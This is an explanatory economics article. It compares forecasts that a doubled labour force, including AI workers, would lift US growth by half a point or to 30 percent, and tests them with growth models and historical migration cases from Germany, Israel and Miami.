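# What a doubled labour force would do to US economic growth: estimates from half a percentage point to 30 percent a year

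## Where do the figures of 3.5 and 30 percent come from?

Economic growth, the yearly rise in what an economy produces, has run at a few percent a year in rich countries for most of the past century. Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how artificial intelligence will change that pace. Suppose the amount of work available to the economy doubles, either because more people arrive or because AI systems do as much work as the whole labour force does now. In the AI version, an *AI worker* is the AI capacity, including any robots it needs, that does the work of one average human worker. Sceptical economists think the doubling might raise US growth from about 3 percent a year to 3.5, while some AI researchers say about 30 percent.

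The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) put a version of this question to Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, in a January interview titled *Tyler Cowen — The #1 bottleneck to AI progress is humans*. He asked Cowen to forget about AI and say what the experts would predict if the world's population and labour force doubled tomorrow. Cowen asked which variable he was supposed to predict, then said energy use would probably double over time. As for the growth rate, he was "not sure it'd be a noticeable difference". (The transcript attributes those words to Patel, but they read as Cowen's reply, and Cowen says again a moment later that he is not sure.) He did not trust models in which growth follows from the number of people, and gave the example of Renaissance Florence, a city of perhaps 60,000 whose achievements nobody could have predicted from its population.

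Patel then reversed the thought experiment and asked whether a world with a tenth of today's people could have an economy of today's size. Cowen said no. He thought that shrinking the population can wreck an economy but growing it doesn't bring a proportional gain, and he admitted that this asymmetry was odd.

Patel asked about the world, and Cowen gave no number in his answer. The figures of half a percentage point and 30 percent come from other sources, and neither was originally an estimate of the effect of doubling the labour force.

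### Which variable?

Cowen's counter-question was fair, because the answer depends on what is measured. *Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, and growth figures normally exclude inflation. Gross world product is the same total for the whole world. Either total can double because twice as many people earn the same income or because the same people earn twice as much.

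*Output per person* is GDP divided by the human population, which excludes AI workers. *Output per worker* is GDP divided by the number of workers, so it depends on whether that number includes AI workers. In an imaginary country of 100 people, 50 of whom work, a GDP of $5 million is $50,000 per person and $100,000 per worker. If the country adds 50 AI workers and GDP rises to $8 million, people are richer, because output per person has risen to $80,000. But productivity has fallen if AI workers are counted, because output per worker is also $80,000, down from $100,000.

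Economists usually treat output as the product of two inputs, labour and *capital*, which means the machines, buildings, software and other equipment people work with. Two countries with the same workforce and the same equipment can still produce different amounts. Economists call the part that neither input explains *total factor productivity*, or TFP. It includes better technology, better organisation and anything statisticians failed to measure. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, describes AI as partly more labour, partly more capital and partly more TFP. He doubts that standard growth models can give reliable answers about it, so he would presumably object to describing AI as a doubled labour force.

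Another important distinction in this debate is between a *level effect*, which raises output once and leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, and a *growth effect*, which permanently changes the rate itself. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes electrification and computers as mainly level effects, because each made people permanently richer but growth then returned to its earlier rate.

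A level effect looks like faster growth while it is happening. Suppose a change raises output once by 50 percent in an economy that otherwise grows at 3 percent a year. If the gain is spread over ten years, measured growth is about 7.3 percent a year for that decade and 3 percent afterwards. If it all comes in one year, growth that year is over 54 percent. A lasting rise in growth from 3 to 3.5 percent would take about 84 years to lift output 50 percent above where 3 percent growth would have put it. So a person could consistently believe that doubling the labour force would make the economy far bigger without changing its long-run growth rate.

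### The half point

Cowen gave his figure before the interview, in a 2023 newspaper column that he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023). His best guess was that advanced AI would add between a quarter and a half of a percentage point to annual US growth, and he stressed the word "guess". In his example, US income per person starts at about $80,000 and grows to almost $215,000 after 50 years at 2 percent a year. With an extra half point, at 2.5 percent, it reaches almost $275,000.

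By the time of the Patel interview, Cowen had replaced the range with "something like half a percentage point a year", and the essay that followed again called it a guess. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that in May 2026 he was still forecasting a rise from 2 percent to 2.5, compared with the 20 or 40 percent that some in Silicon Valley claim. He bases the figure on his judgement that large parts of the economy, including government and health care, will be slow to use AI. In Sana's podcast interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he also cited the late 1990s, when information technology raised US productivity growth by about half a point, as evidence that such a gain is possible. The estimate is an informed opinion supported by one historical comparison, and he does not present it as the output of a model.

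In all of these worked examples, growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. The 3.5 percent figure comes only from adding Cowen's half point to a starting rate of 3 percent.

The figure of 3.5 percent has a second, unrelated source. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a large survey in which respondents predicted that, if AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030, US growth would be 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025. Most of the economists surveyed thought that scenario unlikely.

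### The 30 percent

The 30 percent figure comes from Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a long report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson defined *explosive growth* as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year and asked how likely it was by 2100. In his plain-language summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, he explains that the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and he wanted to know whether it could grow ten times faster. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had already used a similar threshold, 20 to 30 percent, to define "transformative AI".

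The 30 percent figure began as a threshold, a round multiple of recent growth that Davidson chose so that he had a question to test. He put the probability of growth that fast at more than 10 percent. He based this on a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time, and a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth then follows. He also gave a probability of at least 25 percent to the opposite outcome, in which the world economy by 2100 doubles only every 50 years or so, growing about 1.4 percent a year.

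People soon began treating the threshold as a forecast. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* calls it a "startling prediction" that growth could soar to 30 percent, and reports that Ben Jones, an economist Open Philanthropy had recruited to review the work, found the figure implausible. Others do forecast very fast growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares published estimates and describes the highest as predictions of "explosive" growth, in which AI speeds up the generation of ideas and replaces human labour.

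This figure differs from the thought experiment in two further ways. Davidson's fast growth comes from AI labour that keeps multiplying as the economy reinvests its output in more AI systems, which is a much larger change than a single doubling of the workforce. His figure is also for the world, not the US. If a country with a quarter of world output grew at 30 percent while everyone else grew at 3, world output would rise by just under 10 percent that year, far short of his threshold. AI Frontiers had to apply figures for the US, for the world and for productivity across 47 countries to a single US baseline to show forecasts from 0.1 to 30 percent on one chart.

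### The 3 percent baseline

Three percent also describes world growth better than US growth. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast that world output would grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, and US output by 2.3 percent in each year, as Hou (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

A single quarter's growth rate can mislead here, because quarterly rates swing by many times the half percentage point in dispute. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the official US release, shows the economy growing at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 2.2 percent in the second. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts a low of 0.1 percent at the start of 2025.

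The long-run US trend in output per person is steadier. Conversable Economist (2026) plots average US income per person since 1870 against a line that rises by 2 percent a year, and the two stay close apart from events like the Great Depression. Growth in total GDP is roughly growth per person plus growth in population. The old trend therefore gives total growth of about 3 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent, and little more than 2 percent if it hardly grows. Cowen's "normal" 2 percent is at the low end of this range. Adding half a point to growth in today's US economy would therefore mean between 2.5 and 3 percent, so 3.5 is generous to his side of the argument.

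### What the rates do over time

Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a total that includes the earlier increases. At a yearly growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, output after *n* years is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its starting level, and it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Size after 30 years (start = 1) |
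|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.28 | 2.10 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.41 | 2.81 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | about 2,600 |

An economy growing at 3.5 percent a year is 5 percent larger after ten years than one growing at 3 percent, and about 16 percent larger after thirty. That is a lot of money, but few people would notice the difference from one year to the next, as Cowen says of his own estimate.

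After a decade of 30 percent annual growth, the economy would be more than ten times as large as after a decade of 3 percent growth. Davidson illustrates this with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years. Getting from the first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, to billions of smartphones would have taken about four years.

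### Economists and AI researchers on both sides

Economists built the models that produce very fast growth, so the range does not divide neatly between economists and AI researchers. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the literature on these models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. Korinek's own scenarios reach 18 percent a year, according to AI Frontiers. Chad Jones, whose population-based model Cowen rejected in the Patel interview, presented a sharp acceleration and "business as usual" as two scenarios in a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

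People who work on AI are just as divided. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year. Government and private forecasters typically assume 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run, so the median AI company employee expects a boost close to Cowen's. The economists gave the very rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

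The research group Epoch AI argues that explosive growth is a serious possibility but not a certainty. It sees a larger AI labour force as the main cause of such growth.

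## What does doubling the number of workers do to output?

In *The new global labor market*, Richard Freeman (2008) imagined a "mad economist" who doubles the US workforce by cloning it. Twice as many people look for work at the same businesses, so wages fall and unemployment rises. But if the country's capital stock also doubles, demand for labour rises to match, and workers are no worse off than before. Freeman was explaining what happened to wages when China, India and the former Soviet bloc joined the world economy. His example also shows that the effect of extra workers on output depends on how much equipment they have, since a cloned office worker without a desk or computer would add little.

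### With the same machines

A *production function* is a formula for how much an economy can make from given amounts of its inputs. The best known is the Cobb-Douglas function, which takes its name from Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who began testing it against statistics in 1927:

*Y* = *A* × *K*ᵅ × *L*¹⁻ᵅ

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is total factor productivity. If businesses pay for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output, α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Textbooks usually set α at one third.

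The formula is crude, but governments use it. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, describes the whole economy with a single Cobb-Douglas function in its Policy Growth Model. CBO (2021) takes the capital and labour shares from historical income data.

The imaginary country of 100 people, 50 of them workers, has a GDP of $5 million and, in this example, $15 million of capital, or $300,000 per worker. If the number of workers doubles and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of 2 to the power of two thirds, or 1.587, so GDP rises by 59 percent to $7.94 million. Each worker then has only $150,000 of capital, and output per worker falls by 21 percent, from $100,000 to $79,400.

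Wages fall by the same 21 percent, and the return on each dollar of capital rises by 59 percent. CBO assumes that a 1 percent cut in after-tax wages reduces hours worked by about 0.2 percent, so a 21 percent cut would lead people to work about 4 percent less. CBO's estimate is meant for changes in tax policy and may not fit this case well, but it suggests that the true gain in output from adding people would be slightly below 59 percent.

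This calculation may explain part of what Cowen found odd, that losing people does more damage than gaining them does good. If the country lost 45 of its 50 workers and kept its machines, GDP would fall by $3.9 million. If it gained 45, GDP would rise by only $2.7 million, because each extra worker would leave fewer machines per worker. In this model, though, the asymmetry disappears once capital has had time to adjust.

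The 59 percent figure assumes the textbook capital share of one third, which may now be too low for the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) reports a record low for labour's share. If the remaining 47.2 percent counts as capital's share, doubling the workforce raises output by only 44 percent.

### If workers and machines are harder to swap

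Cobb-Douglas also assumes that businesses can switch between labour and capital fairly easily. Economists measure how easily with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which businesses change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. Cobb-Douglas assumes an elasticity of exactly one.

The evidence suggests a lower elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and two problems of method.

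An elasticity of 0.5 lies between those figures and keeps the arithmetic simple. If *K* and *L* are measured relative to their starting values, output relative to its own starting value is

*Y* = 1 / (⅓ ÷ *K* + ⅔ ÷ *L*)

Doubling *L* while *K* stays at 1 gives 1 / (⅓ + ⅓), which is 1.5. GDP rises by 50 percent, to $7.5 million, and output per worker falls by 25 percent. Output is only modestly lower than in the Cobb-Douglas case, but pay falls much more. Labour's share of income falls from two thirds to a half, and the wage falls by 44 percent. With the corrected estimate of 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution, output rises by only 39 percent.

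A lower elasticity also limits how much extra workers can raise output. At an elasticity of 0.5, output stays below three times its starting level however many workers are added, unless capital grows too. A Cobb-Douglas economy has no such limit, but each further gain takes more workers than the last.

If the elasticity is zero, every worker needs a fixed amount of equipment, so the clones are unemployed and produce nothing. The unemployment in Freeman's story could arise this way, or because wages are slow to fall. The Cobb-Douglas calculation rules out the second cause by assuming that everyone who wants a job finds one.

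### After capital catches up

The amount of capital would not stay fixed for decades. Robert Solow's 1956 paper *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* models how it adjusts. In his model, people save a constant fraction of output and invest it in new capital, while the labour force grows at a steady rate set outside the model. Capital per worker rises when investment is more than enough to give new workers as much capital as existing workers have, and falls when investment is less than that. From any starting point, the economy moves towards an equilibrium ratio of capital to labour.

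In a Cobb-Douglas economy with no technical progress, Solow's equilibrium ratio of capital to labour is (*s*/*n*) to the power 1/(1 − α), where *s* is the fraction of output saved and *n* is the growth rate of the labour force. The formula doesn't include the number of workers, so a country that doubles its workforce once, and then has the same *s* and *n* as before, ends up with the same capital per worker. Capital and output have both doubled by then, and output per worker is back at its original level.

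Suppose that in the imaginary country 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the workforce grows by 1 percent and technology improves by 2 percent, which are common textbook values. The country saves 24 percent of its GDP, or $1.2 million. Of this, $750,000 replaces worn-out equipment and the rest increases the capital stock by 3 percent, in line with output. After the workforce doubles, GDP is $7.94 million and the same saving rate yields $1.9 million. Replacing worn-out equipment still takes $750,000, so capital grows by 7.7 percent in the first year instead of 3 percent. Its growth then gradually slows.

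Under these assumptions, output per worker recovers half of its loss in about 12 years. GDP is 87 percent higher after 20 years than it would have been without the doubling, and 92 percent higher after 30. Freeman studied a real doubling and expected the ratio of capital to labour to take about three decades to return to its old level.

The adjustment could be somewhat faster in practice. CBO assumes that people save a little more when returns rise and that foreigners finance part of US investment. If only the United States gained workers, its higher returns would attract money from abroad. Foreign owners would collect part of the income from that investment, so US GDP would recover faster than the income of US residents.

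Exact doubling also requires *constant returns to scale*, which means that doubling every input doubles output. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate between an economist and an AI researcher, Clancy and Besiroglu give the usual justification that a country with twice as much of everything could set up identical copies of what it already does. Solow pointed out that this leaves out scarce resources such as land, which nobody can copy. If land and similar resources earned 5 percent of national income, doubling all the labour and capital would raise output by about 93 percent. A larger workforce might also include more researchers, whose improvements to technology would push the increase above 100 percent.

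### Added people and added AI workers

Output and output per worker are the same whether the new workers are human or AI, if AI workers are counted as workers, because an AI worker by definition does the work of one average person. Output per person differs, because only people count towards the population.

The table shows the Cobb-Douglas example for three kinds of doubling. In one, the new workers bring as many dependants as existing workers have. In another, only workers arrive, as in Freeman's cloning experiment.

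| Added to the country | Population | Output per person, capital fixed | Output per person, capital caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 50 workers and 50 dependants | 200 | $39,700 | $50,000 |
| 50 workers | 150 | $52,900 | $66,700 |
| 50 AI workers | 100 | $79,400 | $100,000 |

Doubling the whole population makes the average person poorer at first and no richer in the end. Adding clones raises output per person, but only because a larger fraction of the population works. With AI workers, output per person rises by 59 percent immediately and by 100 percent eventually. At an elasticity of 0.5, the immediate gain is still 50 percent. So Cowen's doubts about doubling the world's population don't apply directly to AI, at least if the question is how rich people become on average.

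This average can hide a fall in pay. With capital fixed, the 50 human workers in the last row earn 21 percent less than before, because AI workers compete for the same jobs. Their total wages fall from $3.33 million to $2.65 million, while the income of owners of capital and AI workers rises from $1.67 million to $5.29 million. Wages recover only as capital catches up with the larger workforce. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes "artificial labour" as acting like labour in production, but as something people can accumulate and own, like capital.

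A human newcomer can, with training, do most of the tasks in an economy, but an AI system may not be able to. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu guessed that if AI could do 75 percent of all tasks, it might take ten times as many digital workers to match a doubling of all human labour. The definition of an AI worker used here obscures this difficulty, because it would count those ten digital workers as one AI worker.

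### From a one-time gain to yearly growth

Doubling the number of workers once, whether the new workers are human or artificial, raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Solow made a similar point about saving in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987). A country that permanently raises its saving rate will have higher output than it would have had, so it must grow faster for a while, but its long-run growth rate will not change. In his model, lasting growth in output per worker comes only from better technology.

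The faster the new workers arrive, the more they raise annual growth in the meantime. If they raise total output by a factor *F* over *T* years, the extra growth is *F*^(1/*T*) − 1 a year.

| Time over which labour doubles | Extra growth a year if capital is fixed (output up 59%) | Extra growth a year if capital keeps pace (output up 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.7 points | 7.2 points |
| 20 years | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
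| 30 years | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 50 years | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |

Doubling output over 20 years adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, and doubling it over 30 years adds about 2.3. With ordinary growth of 3 percent, total growth would be roughly 6.6 or 5.4 percent. These figures are slightly too high, because capital would grow more slowly than the workforce unless people saved more. If the saving rate stays at 24 percent, the extra growth is about 2.8 points a year over 20 years or 2.0 over 30, and the rest of the gain comes later.

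All of these are well above Cowen's half point. If growth rose from 3 to 3.5 percent a year, output would take 143 years to reach double what it would have been at 3 percent. After 30 years it would be 16 percent higher, which in the Solow model is the gain from 16 percent more workers once capital has adjusted. For the United States, with a labour force of about 165 million, that is about 26 million AI workers.

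So someone who expects an extra half point of annual growth over the next 30 years must disagree with at least one part of the calculation. They might expect far fewer AI workers than a doubling requires, or expect each one to add much less to output than the model implies. Cowen, who argues that adoption will be slow, seems mostly to expect fewer AI workers in actual use.

A full doubling produces something like his number in one case. If all the new workers arrived at once, GDP would jump by 59 percent, and growth would then fall back toward its normal rate as capital caught up. With the textbook values used above, growth would be about 1.1 points above normal over the first decade and a little over half a point above normal over the second. An economist looking only at the second decade could call the effect on growth small, even though the economy would be almost twice as large as it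 would have been without the new workers.

### Why 30 percent takes repeated doublings

Doubling the labour force once can produce 30 percent annual growth, but only for two to three years. If capital keeps pace, doubling labour doubles output, which takes 2.6 years at that rate. If the usual 3 percent growth continues alongside, the added labour has to supply only the remainder, and the faster growth lasts about three years. If capital is fixed, it lasts about two. Growth then returns to its previous rate.

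Growth could stay at 30 percent a year only if *effective labour*, the number of workers adjusted for how productive technology makes them, kept doubling roughly every three years. Without technical progress, ten years of such growth would require the US workforce to grow from 165 million to the equivalent of almost 2.3 billion workers, nearly all of them AI.

Capital would have to grow as fast. If capital stayed fixed, a Cobb-Douglas economy could still grow by 30 percent a year, but labour would have to increase by 48 percent every year. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were 0.5, output growing at 30 percent a year would reach its ceiling of three times the starting level in just over four years, however many workers were added.

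The economy also could not keep as much capital for each dollar of output as it has now. The imaginary country has $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly GDP. To make that stock grow by 30 percent a year while replacing the 5 percent that wears out, it would have to invest 105 percent of its GDP, which is impossible. At its actual saving rate of 24 percent, capital can grow by 30 percent a year only once there is about 69 cents of it per dollar of GDP. By then each worker, AI workers included, would produce a little under half as much as at the start. A country could grow explosively with so little capital per dollar of GDP, but it would need even more AI workers to reach that growth rate and would have to pay for them out of its savings too.

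*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same Cobb-Douglas function, with human and digital workers added together as *L*. It assumes constant returns and no technical progress, but still finds that growth can exceed 30 percent a year, because investment keeps increasing both capital and the number of AI workers. Epoch AI likewise notes that constant returns can be enough if the AI labour force grows fast enough. Solow's original model excluded this possibility because investment could not change the growth rate of its labour force. He remarked in a footnote that "capital cannot be used to produce labor".

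The forecasts of 3.5 and 30 percent therefore assume different amounts of added labour as well as different effects from it. In this model, growth of 30 percent a year for ten years requires between three and four doublings of effective labour. An extra half point of growth a year over the same period requires about 5 percent more workers by the end than there would otherwise have been.

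## What happened when real labour forces grew suddenly?

Freeman invented his mad economist to explain a real event. During the 1990s, China, India and the former Soviet bloc opened to world trade and investment. Freeman estimates that the global economy had 2.93 billion workers in 2000, and would have had 1.46 billion without these countries. They brought little capital, because India and China were poor and much of the Soviet bloc's industry was out of date or too polluting to be worth anything.

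Freeman's accounts of what this did to capital per worker don't agree. In *Labor Market Imbalances* he wrote that the global ratio of capital to labour fell to 61 percent of what it would have been. In *What Really Ails Europe (and America)*, a 2010 article for the online magazine The Globalist, he wrote that the newcomers cut it "by just 55% to 60%". That "by" must be a mistake for "to", because doubling the number of workers would have cut the ratio by only half even if the newcomers had brought no capital. A fall to 61 percent means that they brought about 22 percent as much capital as the old global economy already had. Freeman's 2007 slides, *Globalisation and Developing Labour Market Problems*, chart the ratio under two assumptions about how fast equipment wears out, which may be why he sometimes gives a range.

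If everyone uses the same technology, the Cobb-Douglas formula implies that reducing capital per worker to 61 percent of its level in the smaller global economy lowers output per worker by 15 percent. The doubling did not make world output fall or jump, because the extra 1.47 billion people already had jobs and world GDP already included what they made. It changed which workers competed with each other for investment, so it is much better evidence about wages than about growth.

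Wages rose quickly in the countries that joined, including India and China. The real earnings of urban Chinese workers more than doubled between 1990 and 2002. Workers in other developing countries did worse. Union leaders from Central America, where clothing workers earned three to four times as much as in China, told a 2004 conference that firms were demanding unpaid extra hours and threatening to move to China. In Latin America, the share of non-farm workers who were self-employed rose from 29 percent in the 1980s to 44 percent in the 1990s, which Freeman took as a sign of worsening jobs.

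World growth shows no lasting change and is still close to its average since 1900.

The US labour force has also doubled, but slowly. According to Freeman, it grew from 62 million in 1950 to 126 million in 1990. Many of the new workers in the 1950s and 1960s were women taking paid jobs, who added to the workforce without adding to the population, as AI workers would. From 1980 to 2005 the US economy grew by 3.1 percent a year, and Freeman attributes 1.4 points of this to more labour and 1.7 to higher productivity. Growth of about 3 percent a year therefore already included labour growth fast enough to double the workforce every 50 years, and part of what AI workers add would only replace growth that the United States is losing as its population ages. Freeman calculated that keeping GDP growth at 3.1 percent until 2030 would take 30 million more workers than official projections showed, unless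 productivity grew faster.

### Output in West Germany

About 8 million ethnic Germans arrived in West Germany from eastern Europe between 1945 and 1950, raising the population by about a fifth. Some had fled the Soviet army, and others were forced out by armies, militias and governments. In *Market Size and Spatial Growth* (2022), Michael Peters, an economist at Yale, uses their arrival to test whether a larger population makes an economy more productive.

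The expellees were unusually similar to the people already living there. They spoke German and had almost the same ages and schooling. They also had little choice about where to live. Bombing had damaged almost a quarter of the country's housing, so the occupying authorities sent them mostly to rural areas where homes were still standing. Some counties received hardly anyone, while others almost doubled in population.

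Peters compared more than 500 counties, allowing for their pre-war population density and wartime damage. As a check, he also predicted each county's share of expellees from its distance to the places they had come from. In 1950, income per head did not clearly differ between counties with many expellees and counties with few. By 1961, a county whose expellee share was 10 percentage points higher had an income per head 5 to 6 percent higher, and its share of workers in manufacturing was about 2.5 percentage points higher. Firms had moved to where labour was available, and in 1949 an American official in Bavaria remarked that well-known companies were looking for sites in the countryside near idle workers.

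Comparing counties can't show what happened to the whole country, because a county may gain at its neighbours' expense. Peters therefore fitted a model to his results. In the model, the expellees reduced West German income per head by about 3 percent at first, because farms had more workers but no more land. After 25 years, the expellees had raised income per head by about 12 percent, mainly because a larger workforce supported more manufacturing firms and products. With a fifth more people, total output would be about a third larger, which is more than Solow's model allows. Spread over the 25 years, the gain in income per head is a little under half a percentage point a year. Peters interprets the gain as a level effect.

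Antonio Ciccone and Jan Nimczik (2024), in a comment with the same title as Peters's paper, found that he had used "income per head" for several different measures. For 1935 and 1950 he divided firms' sales by the number of residents. For 1957 to 1974 he divided GDP by the "economic population", a German statistic that adjusts the number of residents for commuting, and for later years by the number of workers. When Ciccone and Nimczik divided 1961 GDP by residents, the estimated gain shrank by a third to a half in the versions that adjust for pre-war conditions, and was mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When they divided it by the number of people working in each county, they found a large gain.

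Peters (2024) replied that he had meant output per worker. His results barely changed when he used his critics' count of workers, so both sides agree that output per worker rose where more expellees settled. It is less clear whether output per person rose, so the 12 percent is better read as a gain per worker.

A separate comparison in south-west Germany found gains on both measures. The American occupation zone admitted refugees, while the French zone restricted them. Ciccone and Nimczik (2023) studied municipalities along the old border between the zones and estimated that the arrival of refugees has made GDP per worker and income per person about 13 percent higher today, and hourly wages about 10 percent higher. As with the counties, some of this may be activity that would otherwise have gone elsewhere in Germany.

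### Capital and wages in Israel

Israel's experience is more useful for seeing how fast capital can catch up. *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market* (Rachel Friedberg, 2001) reports that immigration raised Israel's population by 12 percent between 1990 and 1994, after the Soviet Union lifted its limits on emigration at the end of the 1980s. Most of the migrants came because of conditions at home and had few other places to go, so they were not drawn by a strong Israeli economy.

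*The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union* (Zvi Eckstein and Yoram Weiss, 2001) gives growth rates of gross national product (GNP) before and after the migration began. GNP is close to GDP but counts the income of a country's residents wherever they earn it.

| Israel, growth per year | 1982–1989 | 1989–1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| GNP | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| GNP per person | 1.7% | 1.9% |

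Output growth and population growth both rose by 2.4 percentage points, so output per person kept growing at about its old rate. This is roughly what Solow's model predicts once capital has caught up, but it happened within a few years rather than a few decades.

Part of the explanation is that capital came in from abroad. Some factories also ran extra shifts to get more work out of the same machines. And at first the immigrants added less labour per person than Israelis with similar schooling and experience, judging by their wages, which were only about half as high. Eckstein and Weiss weighted immigrants by these relative wages and found that the ratio of capital to labour stayed roughly constant from 1989 to 1995. Without that adjustment, capital would have appeared to lag further behind labour.

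The effect on other workers' pay is harder to establish. Friedberg's 1997 working paper shows average real wages falling for three years from 1989 and then stagnating. But the average included the immigrants, and the period overlapped with the Palestinian uprising and the Gulf War. Unemployment had begun to rise more than a year before the migration, and by 1995 it was lower than when the migration started.

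Friedberg compared occupations to isolate the effect of immigration on pay. Where immigrants increased an occupation's workforce by 10 percent, Israelis in that occupation earned 3 to 4 percent less. But immigrants might have ended up in occupations where pay was already doing badly, so she predicted which occupations they would enter from the jobs they had held in the Soviet Union, which they had not chosen because of Israeli wages. With this method the negative effect disappeared. The new estimate was positive but too imprecise to show a gain, and the method could not detect a fall in pay that affected every occupation equally.

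Many of the immigrants did not get jobs that used their training. Those who arrived before the end of 1993 included 57,400 engineers, enough to almost triple the 30,200 Israel had in 1989, but many of the newcomers became welders, cleaners or service workers. Eckstein and Weiss estimated that a highly skilled immigrant who arrived at 30 would start on 60 percent of an equivalent Israeli's wage and reach 84 percent by the age of 55.

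### Low-paid workers in Miami

The best-known study of sudden immigration is David Card's (1990) *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*. In 1980 about 125,000 people sailed to Miami from the Cuban port of Mariel within a few months, according to *The Mariel Boatlift Controversy*, Silvia Merler's (2017) review for the think tank Bruegel. They increased the city's labour force by 7 percent, and its supply of less-skilled workers by more. Card found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers, including Cubans who had arrived earlier. He suggested that Miami could absorb the newcomers so quickly because it had already adjusted to earlier waves of immigrants.

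Much of the later dispute is about which workers to look at. A reanalysis that focused on people who had not finished high school estimated that their wages fell by 10 to 30 percent. Its estimates imply that a 10 percent increase in the number of such workers lowers their pay by 5 to 15 percent. For the same percentage increase in labour, the Cobb-Douglas formula, which treats all workers as identical, gives a fall of about 3 percent when capital is fixed. If the reanalysis is right, extra labour lowers wages most for the people whose work it most resembles, and an average over a broader group can hide this.

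Neither side measured Miami's output, so the boatlift can't show whether the city's economy grew in proportion to its workforce.

### The forecast for the United States

CBO has estimated how a more recent inflow will affect the whole US economy. It expected 8.7 million more immigrants between 2021 and 2026 than earlier trends implied. *Effects of the Immigration Surge on the Federal Budget and the Economy*, published in July 2024, projects that they will make GDP, unadjusted for inflation, 3.2 percent larger in 2034 and add a total of $8.9 trillion to it from 2024 to 2034.

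CBO (2024) broke that total down in its June economic outlook. If the immigrants had been exactly like the existing population, they would have added $7.8 trillion. They are more likely to be of working age, which adds $1.5 trillion, but they have less schooling and less US work experience, which subtracts $1.1 trillion. Inventions and improvements by the 3 percent who work in science, technology, engineering or mathematics add $0.6 trillion. A temporary boost, partly from extra house-building, accounts for the rest.

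The Baker Institute's *Immigration Growth* notes that the July study does not report GDP per person. However, in a passage quoted by the blog Jabberwocking, CBO projects that inflation-adjusted GDP will be about 2 percent higher in 2034 and GDP per person 0.8 percent lower, which implies a population about 2.8 percent larger. Spread over 2021 to 2034, the gain in total GDP adds only about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth.

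CBO has since cut its immigration forecasts. Fortune (2026) reports that it now expects the population to grow by 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, half the rate it forecast a year earlier, with 2.4 million fewer working-age people in 2035. CBO's January 2026 demographic projections show that the population would start to shrink in 2030 if there were no immigration. Its economic outlook from the same month forecasts average economic growth of 1.8 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, with generative AI raising productivity while lower immigration slows the growth of the labour force. By the reasoning of the 2024 estimate, fewer immigrants should mean a smaller GDP but a slightly higher GDP per person.

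CBO's figures are projections from a model, so unlike the German and Israeli results they can't confirm that the model is right.

### How far AI workers resemble migrants

Even the largest of these national inflows was much smaller than a doubling of the labour force, so the Cobb-Douglas formula with fixed capital predicts a much smaller fall in output per worker than the 21 percent it predicts for a doubling.

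| Inflow | Increase in workers or population | Predicted fall in output per worker | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1945–50 | 20% | 6% | 3% fall, then a 12% gain after 25 years (Peters's model) |
| Israel, 1990–92 | 12% | 4% | Small, temporary dip in average wages (Eckstein and Weiss) |
| Miami, 1980 | 7% | 2% | Almost none on less-skilled workers' wages (Card) |

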